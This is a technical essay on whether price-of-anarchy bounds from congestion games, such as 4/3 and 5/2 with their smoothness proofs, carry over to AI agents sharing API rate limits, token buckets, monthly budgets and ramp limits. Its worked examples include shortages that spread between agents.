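# Do price-of-anarchy bounds from congestion games hold when AI agents use up shared compute, quotas and budgets?

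## Congestion games and how their price-of-anarchy bounds are proved

Suppose two AI agents run under one API key, the credential a model provider uses to identify a customer and meter its traffic. One agent reconciles invoices and the other writes software tests. They exchange no messages and their tasks do not overlap, but both draw on the same allowance of requests and tokens, so heavy traffic from one can slow the other. Game theorists have studied this kind of indirect conflict since the 1970s using congestion games, whose textbook examples are drivers on a road network and traffic on the internet.

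The best-known results about congestion games are price-of-anarchy bounds, which limit how much worse the overall outcome can be when every agent chooses for itself instead of following a central plan. For simple kinds of congestion the bound is low, a factor of 4/3 in some settings and 5/2 in others. Researchers derived these figures for resources that slow down as more agents use them, but an API allowance can also run out, and a monthly budget may not reset until the next month. Whether the bounds still hold for these resources depends on what the proofs assume.

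### The model

A congestion game has a finite number of agents (called players in the literature) and resources. Each agent chooses one set of resources from its own list of permitted sets and uses every resource in that set. For a driver, the set is the roads along a route; for a software agent, it might be a model endpoint and a search tool. The load xₑ on a resource e is the number of agents using it. Each resource has a cost function cₑ, and every agent using the resource incurs a cost of cₑ(xₑ). This cost depends only on the load, not on which agents use the resource or what they did earlier. An agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in its chosen set. Cost usually means delay, but the same mathematics applies to money.

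Add up all the agents' costs and the result is the social cost. For an outcome s, meaning a complete list of everyone's choices, the social cost is C(s). One can count it by resource instead of by agent, since xₑ agents each pay cₑ(xₑ):

C(s) = Σₑ xₑ · cₑ(xₑ)

An equilibrium here means a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. It is pure if no agent randomizes. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost of any outcome, so it is never below 1. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points out that a bound on the worst equilibrium covers all of them, so nobody has to predict which one will occur.

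Suppose the two agents under the shared key can each send their requests to endpoint A or endpoint B. Endpoint A answers in 10 seconds when one agent uses it and in 20 seconds when both do. Endpoint B always takes 21 seconds. If both agents use A, each waits 20 seconds, and neither gains by moving to B. This is the only equilibrium, because an agent alone on B could cut its wait from 21 seconds to 20 by joining the other on A. The total wait is 40 seconds. A dispatcher who sent one agent to each endpoint would reduce it to 31, so the price of anarchy is 40/31, or about 1.29. The whole loss arises because the agent that joins A shortens its own wait by one second but lengthens the other agent's by ten, which it ignores when choosing.

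When a choice combines several resources, adding a free option can raise the agents' total cost. Roughgarden's (2016) lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* gives an example in which two agents have to cross a network. One route has a link that costs twice its load, followed by a link that costs 12. The other has a link that costs 5, followed by one that costs five times its load. A free link joins the midpoints of the two routes. In the optimum, the agents take separate routes, with costs of 14 and 10, for a total of 24. At equilibrium, both use the free link to combine the two load-dependent links, and each has a cost of 4 + 10 = 14. The total is then 28, which gives a ratio of 7/6. Without the free link, the optimum is an equilibrium.

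### Why an equilibrium always exists

A bound on equilibria would be of little use in a game that had none. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium. The proof rests on a single number, now known as Rosenthal's potential. For each resource, sum the costs at loads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the current load, and then add the results over all resources:

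Φ(s) = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)]

Φ can be read as the total cost when agents arrive at each resource one after another and each incurs the cost at the load it finds, counting itself. The order of arrival doesn't change the sum, so we can treat an agent considering a switch as the last to arrive at every resource. If it switches, Φ falls by cₑ(xₑ) on each resource it leaves, which is the agent's old cost there, and rises by cₑ(xₑ + 1) on each resource it joins, which is its new cost there. Resources in both its old and new choices are unaffected. The change in Φ therefore exactly equals the change in that agent's own cost.

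A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so some outcome has the lowest Φ. That outcome is a pure equilibrium, because any switch that lowered an agent's own cost would also lower Φ. Agents who take turns making improving switches must also eventually stop, because Φ falls with every switch and can take only finitely many values.

In the endpoint example, the potential Φ is 10 + 20 = 30 when both agents use A, 10 + 21 = 31 when they split, and 21 + 21 = 42 when both use B. Φ is lowest when both use A, where the total wait is 40 seconds. It differs from the social cost there because it counts only 10 seconds for one of the agents, although both wait 20. Each selfish move lowers Φ, but the outcome that minimizes Φ can have a higher social cost than the optimum.

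How far the potential can lie from the social cost depends on the cost functions. If they are straight lines, cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ with aₑ and bₑ nonnegative, the potential is always between half the social cost and the full social cost. The equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore has a social cost at most twice the optimum. But a game can have worse equilibria, and the price of anarchy is set by the worst one, so bounding it needs a different argument.

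### The classic bounds

For straight-line costs, the price-of-anarchy bound depends mainly on how large each agent is relative to the total. If there are very many agents and each is tiny, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, which Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2000 for traffic networks. An example going back to the economist Arthur Pigou reaches this bound. Agents choose between one endpoint whose delay equals the fraction of agents using it and another whose delay is always 1. At equilibrium, all agents use the first endpoint, and the average delay is 1. If half used each endpoint, the average delay would be ½·½ + ½·1 = 3/4.

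With a finite number of agents, each adding a whole unit of load, the price-of-anarchy bound is 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved this in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005), and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein reached the same bound independently that year. This bound and the 4/3 bound for tiny users are both tight, and Sakos (2025) still presents them as such in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*. A few agents sharing one key fit the finite case, while the customers of a large cloud region, taken together, are closer to the tiny-user case.

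Several refinements matter for software agents. The values below are all for straight-line costs, with social cost defined as the sum of the agents' costs.

| Setting | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Very many tiny users | 4/3 |
| Two agents | 2 |
| Three or more agents | 5/2 |
| N agents who all have the same menu | (5N − 2)/(2N + 1) |
| Agents that add unequal amounts of load | about 2.618 |
| Agents who each pick one resource from a common list, pure equilibria only | 4/3 |

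The formula for a common menu gives a bound of 1.86 for three agents and 2.29 for ten, approaching 5/2 as the number grows. It would apply to copies of the same agent with the same tools. The row for unequal loads applies to agents whose requests differ in size. Rosenthal's argument requires all agents to have equal loads, but Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis found a potential that works for unequal loads when cost is a straight-line function of load, so a pure equilibrium still exists in that case. With other cost functions, Roughgarden notes, games with unequal loads may have none.

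These figures bound the sum of costs, so a particular agent can still do much worse. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also measured outcomes by the cost to the worst-off agent, and found that the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of agents. Take their example with 91 agents, where using a resource costs each agent the number of agents on it. One agent must use a particular set of ten resources. Each of the other 90 can use either ten private resources or one assigned resource from that set, with nine agents assigned to each. Every agent has a cost of 10 if the 90 use their private resources. If they all move to the shared ones, their own costs stay at 10, so none of them gains by switching back, but the cost to the agent with no alternative rises to 100. The total rises only from 910 to 1,000, so an operator who watched the total would hardly notice that one agent's cost had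 increased tenfold.

### The smoothness proof

The proof of the 5/2 bound takes only a few lines. Let s be an equilibrium and o an optimal outcome. Write Cᵢ(s) for agent i's cost in s, and Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for what agent i would pay if it alone switched to its part of the optimum while everybody else stayed put. Because s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by that switch. Summing over all agents gives

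C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Now look at one resource, with load z in the equilibrium and load y in the optimum. It appears on the right-hand side once for each of the y agents whose optimal choice includes it. Each of those agents, switching alone, would meet a load of at most z + 1. If the resource costs its load, it contributes at most y(z + 1). Christodoulou and Koutsoupias bounded this product with an inequality that holds for all nonnegative whole numbers:

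y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

The inequality is immediate for y = 0. For y = 1 it reduces to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number z, with equality at z = 1 and z = 2. It fails at z = 1.5, so the argument requires whole numbers of agents. For y ≥ 2, the difference between the two sides is a quadratic in z with no real roots, and the inequality is strict.

In this inequality y² is the resource's contribution to the social cost of the optimum, and z² its contribution to the social cost of the equilibrium. Adding up over all resources gives

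C(s) ≤ (5/3)·C(o) + (1/3)·C(s)

and moving the last term to the left gives C(s) ≤ (5/2)·C(o). General straight lines work the same way: multiply the inequality by aₑ, and note that the fixed part bₑ only helps.

Roughgarden saw that a large share of the price-of-anarchy proofs in the literature follow this template, and named it a smoothness argument. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and o,

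Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s)

With λ positive and μ below 1, the same rearrangement bounds the price of anarchy by λ/(1 − μ). Here λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives 5/2. *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) lists the constants for tiny users as 1 and 1/4. A tiny user who switches doesn't change the load, so the product to bound is yz instead of y(z + 1). This is never more than y² + z²/4, because the difference is the square of y − z/2. The bound is then 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. The entire gap between 4/3 and 5/2 comes from the "+ 1", which is the load that one full-sized agent adds when it switches.

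The first line of the proof assumes that the social cost equals the sum of the agents' own costs. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) examines what happens when the two differ. If the agents' costs add up to less than the social cost, even in a single outcome, the standard argument does not apply. If they always add up to more, the argument gives a valid bound, but one that is higher than necessary. The first case is more likely under a shared API key, because an agent built to finish its task quickly may ignore the bill its owner receives. The paper repairs the argument by adding the gap between the social cost and the agents' costs to the left-hand side of the smoothness condition. This gives a bound whenever suitable constants exist, but one has to derive them for the new condition rather than assume 5/3 and 1/3.

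### A game that meets the bound exactly

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used a three-agent game to show that the constant 5/2 cannot be improved. The game has six resources, h₁ to h₃ and g₁ to g₃, and each agent using a resource incurs a cost equal to the number of agents on it. Agent i chooses between a short set, {hᵢ, gᵢ}, and a long set, {gᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₋₁, hᵢ₊₁}, where the indices wrap around so that 1 follows 3.

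| Agent | Short set | Long set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₃, h₂ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₃, h₁, h₃ |
| 3 | h₃, g₃ | g₁, h₂, h₁ |

If all three agents pick their short sets, no resource is shared and each agent has a cost of 2, which gives the optimal total of 6. If all three pick their long sets, every h carries two agents and every g carries one, so each agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. If one agent then switched to its short set, its h would have load 3 and its g load 2, so its cost would still be 5. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and its total is 15/6 = 5/2 times the optimum. Every resource has load 1 in the optimum and load 1 or 2 in the equilibrium. The whole-number inequality holds with equality at these loads, so every step of the proof is an equality for this game.

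This equilibrium, however, depends on each agent being exactly indifferent between its current set and its short set. Suppose agent 1 switches to its short set, which leaves its cost unchanged. Agent 2's cost is still 5, but switching to its own short set would now reduce it to 3. Once agent 2 switches, agent 3's cost is 6, and switching would reduce it to 2. A single move on a tie thus leads all the agents to the optimum, and the potential falls from 12 to 10 to 6 along the way. The optimum is a strict equilibrium, since an agent that deviated on its own would raise its cost from 2 to 6.

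*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, September 2026) proves that the tie in this example occurs in every congestion game that attains the worst-case ratio for its class, with every agent indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its part of the optimum. The paper measures how far a game is from such a tie by its stability margin, S. This is the total of what the agents would lose by switching, one at a time, to their parts of the optimum, divided by the social cost at equilibrium. With this margin, the sum on the right of the smoothness proof's first line becomes (1 + S)·C(s), and rearranging gives a bound of λ/(1 − μ + S), or 1 if 1 is larger. Seaton and Brown had published this formula in 2023. For straight-line costs it is 5/(2 + 3S), which is 2.5 at S = 0, about 2.17 at S = 0.1, and 1.43 at S = 0.5. Hill and colleagues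 replace the formula with a linear program, which gives strictly lower bounds for some polynomial costs at some margins and also covers games with tolls.

They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare and that agents can escape them by randomizing among equally good choices. That is reasonable for the exact worst case but less reassuring for games close to it. If each g in the three-agent game costs 1.1 times its load, each agent's cost in the bad equilibrium is 5.1 and would be 5.2 after switching, so all three strictly prefer to stay and have no equally good choices to randomize among. The optimum costs each agent 2.1, so the ratio is 2.43, which is exactly what the formula gives for this game's margin of about 0.02. A small preference for staying is enough to sustain the bad equilibrium, and it lowers the ratio very little. The result is reassuring mainly for systems where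 agents at equilibrium would lose a lot by switching.

### Learning agents and changing populations

Software agents seldom compute an equilibrium. They try actions, observe the results and adjust. The smoothness argument also covers much of this behaviour, because the only equilibrium property it uses is that each agent does no worse than it would by switching to oᵢ, one particular fixed choice.

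The same fact holds on average under no-regret learning. An agent's regret after many rounds of the same game is its total cost minus what its total cost would have been under the best single fixed choice in hindsight, given what the others actually did. A learning rule has no regret if the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Since oᵢ is one of the fixed choices, a no-regret agent does at least as well as oᵢ in the long run. By summing over the agents, applying smoothness in every round and averaging, Roughgarden proved that the average social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that vanishes with time. The 5/2 bound therefore applies even if the agents cycle through their choices forever.

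Bounds that come from other kinds of proof may not hold beyond pure equilibria. One example is the 4/3 bound for agents who each pick one resource from a common list. Roughgarden describes four agents and six identical resources, where an agent's cost is the number of agents using its resource. In any pure equilibrium the agents spread out and each has a cost of 1, which is optimal. But it is also an equilibrium for every agent to pick a resource uniformly at random. Each agent's expected cost is then 1 for itself plus 3 × 1/6 for the others, or 3/2, which is more than 4/3 times the optimum. Identical agents that choose among identical endpoints without coordinating look much more like the random equilibrium than the pure one.

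The bound is weaker when agents are only close to equilibrium. If no agent could cut its cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε by changing its own choice, the smoothness constants for straight-line cost functions give a bound of (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε). An ε of 0.1 raises the bound from 2.5 to about 2.9, and an ε of 0.5 raises it to 5. These constants give no bound when ε is 2 or more.

Convergence is also reasonably fast. Foster and colleagues showed that even Hedge, a standard rule that shifts probability toward choices with a good record, quickly brings average cost close to the bound, if the bound is loosened to a slightly larger multiple of the optimum. With ten agents, ten choices each, straight-line costs, and an accuracy parameter of 0.05, the average social cost is at most 2.7 times the optimum plus about 750 divided by the number of rounds, on a scale where one agent's cost in one round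 is at most 1. After a thousand rounds, that extra term is 0.75 for the whole group. Hedge requires the cost of each unused choice, which an agent behind an API usually cannot see. For agents that observe only the cost of what they did, Foster and colleagues give another algorithm with the same kind of guarantee but slower convergence.

Agents also come and go as tasks start and finish. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) let each agent drop out after every round with probability p and let an arbitrary newcomer replace it. The best fixed choice over the whole history is a poor benchmark when the game keeps changing, so they require low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every long enough stretch of rounds. Learning rules with this property give less weight to the distant past. One departure can also change every agent's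 part in the optimum, and agents can't learn to follow an optimum that changes every round. Lykouris and colleagues therefore compare the agents with a plan that is slightly worse than optimal but changes little when one agent leaves. They prove that such a plan exists using differential privacy, a field that designs algorithms whose output barely depends on any one person's data. The agents don't need to know the plan, because it is used only in the proof.

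For straight-line costs, the bound is (5/2)(1 + η) for any η above zero, provided that turnover is low enough. The permitted turnover probability, p, hardly depends on the number of agents, so in a large population many agents can change in every round. But the permitted p shrinks with the tenth power of the number of resources, m. With ten resources and η = 0.1, the theorem as written requires p to be well under one in 10¹⁸, which for any real system means no turnover. This condition is sufficient, but the bound is not known to fail when turnover is higher, and Foster and colleagues later raised the permitted turnover and allowed simpler learning rules. These theorems show that slow change does not break the bound in principle, but they do not guarantee that the bound holds at the turnover rate of an actual fleet of agents.

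### What the proofs assume

The guarantees rest on six premises.

1. Cost depends only on the current load. Rosenthal's potential and the smoothness proof both work resource by resource with cₑ(xₑ), and leave no room for who is asking or for what happened earlier.

2. Costs rise gently. The constants 5/3 and 1/3 belong to straight lines. For polynomial costs of degree p, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the price of anarchy grows like p raised to a power proportional to p, and a hard limit is steeper than any polynomial.

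3. Every agent is served. An agent in a congestion game may pay a great deal, but it always gets the resources it chose. The model contains no refused request and no abandoned task.

4. The agents' own costs add up to the social cost. If some of the cost falls on a person or a budget that no agent takes into account, the first line of the smoothness proof fails.

5. Rounds are independent. Each round starts afresh, and today's choices leave nothing behind for tomorrow. The no-regret argument needs this as well, because it asks what another choice would have cost in a given round while holding everything else in that round fixed.

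6. Agents are at equilibrium or have no regret, at least approximately. They may get there by calculation, by learning or by luck, but they have to do about as well as their best fixed choice would have done.

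## What it means for a shared resource to be used up

Roads and API allowances are both pools, meaning common supplies that several agents draw on, but they run short in different ways. A road that is jammed at nine is clear by noon, and morning traffic doesn't reduce the road space available in the afternoon. If agents spend a monthly budget by the tenth, nothing is left for the rest of the month. Only the road comes close to the premise that each round starts afresh.

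We can state the difference exactly with an update rule, which calculates a pool's level in the next round, B′, from its current level, B, and the total agents take this round, x.

| Pool | Update rule | Effect of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Server that slows under load | None: full capacity is there in every round | Longer waits while the load lasts |
| Token bucket with refill r and maximum M | B′ = min(M, B + r − x) | Refusals until enough has flowed back |
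| Fixed budget of size M | B′ = B − x until the reset date, then B′ = M | Nothing more until that date |
| Stock with growth factor g and ceiling K | B′ = min(K, g·(B − x)) | Less growth, or none ever again |

The basic congestion game describes only the server. Agents can run down the other three pools, and the game has no variable for how much is left in them.

### Servers that slow down

A language-model server works on many requests at once, in repeated passes that each add about one token to each answer in progress. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) models the time a pass takes as α + Xδ, where X is the number of requests in progress. α is the time spent on work that doesn't depend on load, such as reading the model's weights from memory, and δ is the time an average request adds. At light to moderate load,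 the paper's predictions of the average time between output tokens were off by about 5% for one language model and 8% for another.

Costs like these look like a good fit for the 5/2 bound, but that depends on how the agents generate load. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, fit a straight line to the whole response time, L = C₁ + nC₂, where n is again the number of requests in progress. In a stable system, n equals the arrival rate q multiplied by the time each request stays, which is L. Substituting qL for n gives

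L = C₁ / (1 − qC₂)

If C₁ is 10 seconds and C₂ is half a second, the response time is 20 seconds at one request per second and 100 seconds at 1.8 requests per second. The straight line applies to agents that each keep one call open and wait for the answer, because the number of agents fixes n. The curve applies to agents that send calls on a timer, whether or not earlier calls have finished. It rises without limit as q approaches 1/C₂, and the 5/2 bound does not cover it.

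Real servers also stop accepting work at some point. Kong and colleagues left out the highest request rates, where the server begins to interrupt requests and response times become unstable. Anthropic can return an "overloaded" error when traffic is high across all its users. On Google Cloud's pay-as-you-go service for Gemini models, a 429 error, the standard web code for too many requests, indicates contention for shared capacity rather than an exhausted quota. A model in which servers slow down but never refuse work is therefore a fair description only below saturation.

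### Allowances that refill

Most rate limits are token buckets or close variants. Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests* describes the one for Azure Resource Manager, the service that cloud customers use to inspect and change their resources. For read requests, the bucket holds 250 tokens and refills at 25 per second. If agents send 250 reads in one second, the next second starts with 250 + 25 − 250 = 25 tokens. If they then send 25 reads per second, the level stays at 25. If they stop instead, the bucket is full again nine seconds later.

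Language-model providers usually apply several such limits at once. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organization has separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and the allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over shorter intervals, so a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one per second.

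The rule for what counts toward x matters as much as the size of the bucket. For most models, Anthropic leaves out input tokens that the server reads from its cache of earlier prompts, and it counts output tokens only as the model produces them. OpenAI counts either the maximum answer length set by the caller or an estimate based on the length of the request, whichever is larger. An agent that sets a maximum of 30,000 tokens and receives 500 therefore uses up 30,000 tokens of the shared allowance. For capacity that a customer reserves in advance, Microsoft's *Operate provisioned deployments in production* says that the service counts an estimate when the call starts and corrects it when the call ends, so an inflated maximum blocks other agents only while the call is running.

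OpenAI warns in *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* that unsuccessful requests also count toward the per-minute limits and that constant resending can prolong the problem. In the update rule, x then includes requests that did no work, and agents that retry too quickly use up the refill that would have ended the shortage. The throughput they lose depends on how long they wait between attempts.

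### Budgets and stocks

A monthly spending cap does not refill during the month. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its three standard usage tiers. An organization that reaches its cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit. OpenAI enforces monthly limits for organizations, projects and individual keys. It also sells prepaid credit, which has no reset date, so an agent that uses up the balance has to wait until a person adds money.

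Agents can stay within a rate limit and still use up a budget. In July 2026, Google listed a limit of $200 in any ten minutes for some Gemini customers in its second tier, and a billing cap of $2,000. Agents spending at the maximum permitted rate would reach that cap in 100 minutes.

Agents can easily mistake one kind of shortage for another. Anthropic returns the same 429 status and general error type for an empty bucket, which may recover in seconds, and for a monthly cap, which may last for weeks. The two cases have different specific error codes, and the response for a monthly cap never includes a suggested waiting time. An agent that reads only the status will keep retrying after reaching the cap, even though the budget cannot recover before the month ends.

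A stock differs from a budget because whatever is left of it can grow. For example, suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the boats leave doubles by the next season, up to that limit. If they catch 50 tonnes from a full lake, it recovers to 100. If they catch 80, it recovers only to 40, and if they catch everything, it stays empty. A token bucket, by contrast, refills at the same rate r however low its level has fallen.

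### Allowances that grow with use

Some limits do depend on past use, but in the opposite direction from a fishery. Anthropic applies what it calls ramp limits, which cap how fast an organization's token use on a model can grow. If P is the organization's highest use in any minute of the recent past, s a fixed step, A₀ a starting amount and R the ordinary rate limit, its allowance for the next minute is

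A′ = min(R, max(A₀, P + s))

The step and the starting amount vary by model. Suppose they are 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, with an ordinary limit of 500,000. An organization that has recently peaked at 200,000 tokens per minute can use 250,000 in the next minute, and if it does, 300,000 in the minute after that. The allowance falls again after a quiet period, but never below 100,000. More successful traffic now therefore means a higher allowance later under a ramp limit, unlike in a fishery, where a larger catch now means less growth later.

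OpenAI has a similar limit, and advises customers above one million input tokens per minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million takes six steps, or an hour and a half. Usage tiers also limit growth, but over longer periods. In May 2026, Google Cloud gave organizations a baseline of 500,000 tokens per minute on its Gemini Pro models if they had spent between $10 and $250 in the previous 30 days, and two million if they had spent more than $2,000.

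Agents under a ramp limit can therefore help one another across rounds while competing within each round. A batch job that runs at eight o'clock raises the ceiling for an agent that starts shortly afterwards, but if both start in the same minute, they must share the same permitted increase. Because the ceiling depends on the recent peak, holding back now does not leave more for later, as it would with a lake. An operator who expects a rush even has a reason to send unneeded traffic to keep that peak high.

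### Agents with no task in common

Suppose an organization has one agent that reviews long contracts and another that answers short questions from customers. Both call Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic's lowest standard limits are 500,000 input tokens and 4,000 requests per minute. If the contract agent sends ten calls of 50,000 uncached tokens each, it empties the token bucket, and the organization's other agents can't use the model until some of the allowance returns. An agent that tracked only the remaining requests would still see 3,990 of 4,000 available.

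The allowance refills at about 8,300 tokens per second. If the contract agent stops, a 2,000-token question can go through after a quarter of a second. If it keeps sending ten such calls a minute, its demand equals the entire refill, and another agent's request can get through only by taking tokens the contract agent would have used. Enforcing the limit over shorter intervals, or limiting how fast usage can rise, might block part of the first burst, but both agents would then have requests refused. Caching would help more, because if 45,000 tokens of each contract prompt came from the cache, the ten calls would use only a tenth of the allowance. The customer-service agent's access therefore depends on how someone else wrote the contract prompts.

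Giving each agent its own key does not separate their usage unless the organization has also capped its parts individually, because the limit applies to the whole organization. Google likewise applies its limits per project, not per key. Changing models helps only if the new model has its own limit. Anthropic counts traffic to four older Opus models against one combined limit, and OpenAI has shared limits for some model families.

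Tools can connect agents in the same way. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes two limits of different sizes that apply to the same count of requests. A user can make 5,000 requests per hour with personal access tokens, while some company-owned apps can make 15,000 on the same user's behalf. If such an app makes 10,000 requests, it has 5,000 left, but the user's personal tokens have none. The app would then lock out an agent working with one of those tokens, even if the two have no other connection.

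A congestion game represents this without describing the agents' tasks. The resources are the request allowance, the input-token allowance and the output-token allowance. The contract agent's set contains those three plus a document store, and the customer-service agent's set contains the same three plus a customer database. Each agent affects the other only through the load on the three resources they share. The costs don't depend on whether the agents have related goals or know of each other. GitHub's case fits less well because the basic game requires a cost that depends only on the load, and on GitHub the same count leads to refusal for one agent but not for another.

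### How a shortage spreads

A shortage that begins in one pool can also harm an agent that never used that pool. Suppose agent A can use only pool 1, agent B can use either pool, and agent C can use only pool 2. Each user of pool 1 has a cost of 5 times the pool's load, and each user of pool 2 has a cost of 4 times the pool's load.

| Situation | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
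| A is absent, B uses pool 1 | – | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| A arrives, B stays on pool 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| A arrives, B moves to pool 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 21 |

When A arrives, B can cut its cost from 10 to 8 by moving. The move doubles C's cost, even though C has no pool in common with A. The new outcome is the only equilibrium and has the lowest possible total cost, 21, compared with 24 if B stays. The price of anarchy is therefore exactly 1 and does not reflect C's loss.

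In this game C still gets an answer, only more slowly, but with a hard allowance some of C's requests may go unanswered. For example, suppose A empties pool 1, and pool 2 provides 100,000 tokens per minute, of which C normally uses 80,000. If B brings 60,000 tokens of work to pool 2 and its requests arrive first, C gets 40,000, half of what it needs.

Some cloud services make B's move automatic. Microsoft's *Manage traffic with spillover for provisioned deployments* explains how to send requests to a standard deployment whenever a customer's reserved capacity is full. Any agent already relying on the standard deployment then shares it with the overflow. Microsoft notes that standard deployments draw on capacity shared among customers, so the chain may even extend from one company to another.

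### What the basic game leaves out

Load in a standard congestion game is the number of agents using a resource, so the contract agent and the customer-service agent would each add one unit. Weighted congestion games, which have the bound of about 2.618, instead give each agent a fixed demand and add up the demands. But software agents often decide how much to use as well as where to use it. They can read one file or a hundred, and try a problem once or ten times.

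Harks and Klimm (2010), in *Congestion Games with Variable Demands*, add that decision. Each agent chooses a set of resources and a demand dᵢ, which it places on every resource in the set. Its payoff is

Uᵢ(dᵢ) − dᵢ · Σₑ cₑ(ℓₑ)

where Uᵢ is the benefit it gets from its demand, ℓₑ is the total demand on resource e, and the sum runs over the resources it has chosen. Take two agents and a single pool whose cost per unit equals the total demand, and let each unit be worth 12 to the agent that uses it. If one agent takes 4 units, the other's payoff from taking d is 12d − d(d + 4), which is highest at d = 4. At equilibrium each therefore takes 4 and has a payoff of 16. If each took 3, each would have 18. The agents together take 8 units where 6 would be best, and their total payoff is 32 instead of 36, a ratio of 9/8. In the basic game, two agents with only one pool to choose from would have no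 decision to make and could lose nothing.

Equilibria are also harder to guarantee once demand can vary. Harks and Klimm proved that, for smooth and strictly rising costs, every game with variable demand has a pure equilibrium only if the permitted cost functions are all straight lines or all exponentials of the form a·e^(φℓ) with the same φ. Straight lines are the only cost functions that guarantee agents will stop after finitely many improvements of at least some minimum size. These results assume that an agent's cost grows in proportion to its own demand, as a bill for tokens does. If all agents on a resource incur the same cost regardless of how much each sends, which is more like a shared delay, even straight lines do not guarantee an equilibrium.

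The basic game also leaves out the order of arrival. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of eleven coding agents working at once through one API key and one network proxy. Eight agents finished. Two failed when their connections were reset and one when it received a gateway error, each after using about 45,000 tokens. None of the failures was a rate-limit refusal. The paper attributes the difference to timing, because the agents that finished happened to spread out their requests, and it estimates that gaps of five seconds would have let all eleven finish. That estimate comes from a single incident, but the unequal outcomes do not fit a congestion game, in which agents that choose the same resources have the same cost. Here, three agents lost all their work while the other eight completed theirs.

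Reserved capacity is designed to produce the same division. Microsoft refuses requests immediately when utilization reaches 100%, so that requests already accepted finish at a predictable speed. Rosenthal's potential does not depend on the order of arrival, but that order determines who gets an answer when a server is full or a bucket is empty.

The last omission is how much of the resource earlier rounds have left. Ten calls of 50,000 tokens succeed when the bucket is full and fail when it is empty, although the load is the same. The cost function would have to depend on the amount remaining, B, as well as the load, x, so c(x) would become c(x, B). The agents' choices in one round would then change the game they play in the next. This effect is called carryover, and neither weighted nor variable demands account for it.

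### When an empty pool is a loss

Depletion of a token bucket can be a sign that nothing was wasted, although people who manage fisheries have good reason to treat depletion as a sign of failure. For example, if agents take 250 reads at once from Microsoft's 250-read bucket and then 25 in every following second, they complete 1,725 reads in 60 seconds and leave 25 in the bucket. If they take only 10 reads per second, they complete 600 and leave the bucket full, but 900 reads are lost for good because 15 reads' worth of refill arrives each second with no room for it.

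Leaving the bucket full is wasteful only when work is waiting, and then a central planner would empty it too. An empty bucket therefore raises the price of anarchy only if the planner would have used the allowance better. For example, the contract agent might have been rereading a file it didn't need while the customer-service agent had an urgent question, or refused requests might have used up part of the refill. A reserve can also be worth keeping when urgent bursts are likely, since a full bucket can absorb 250 reads at once.

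Fixed budgets need a different test. Money left unspent under a monthly cap stays with the owner, whereas a bucket's unused refill is lost. Reaching the cap early may be right if the early work was the most valuable. If it wasn't, the agents can't recover by waiting a few seconds, as they can with a bucket.

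## Hard limits within a single round

Limits can cause losses even when every round starts afresh. Serving systems for language models cap how many requests one GPU, the processor that runs the model, may handle together. According to *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026), engineers set this cap partly to keep the GPU from running out of memory. An extra request slows the others a little until the GPU reaches its cap, after which any new request has to wait or go elsewhere. The 4/3 and 5/2 bounds depend on cost rising in a straight line, so they do not cover this jump.

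### Steeper costs, weaker bounds

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, worked out how the bound for tiny users depends on the cost function. If every cost is a polynomial of degree at most p with no negative coefficients, the price of anarchy is at most

1 / [1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p + 1)/p)]

This gives a price of anarchy of 4/3 for straight-line costs, 1.63 for quadratic costs, 1.90 for cubic costs and 3.51 for costs of degree 10. For large degree p, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p/ln p.

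The layout of the network doesn't change these values, because two endpoints are enough to reach them. Suppose one endpoint's delay is x¹⁰, where x is the fraction of agents using it, and the other's delay is always 1. At equilibrium, all agents use the first endpoint and wait 1. A planner would move 21% of them to the second, which would cut the delay for the rest to 1/11. When delay rises more steeply with load, fewer agents have to move and the others gain more, so selfish choice wastes more. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the bound rises much faster with the degree of the delay function when each agent makes up a non-negligible share of the load.

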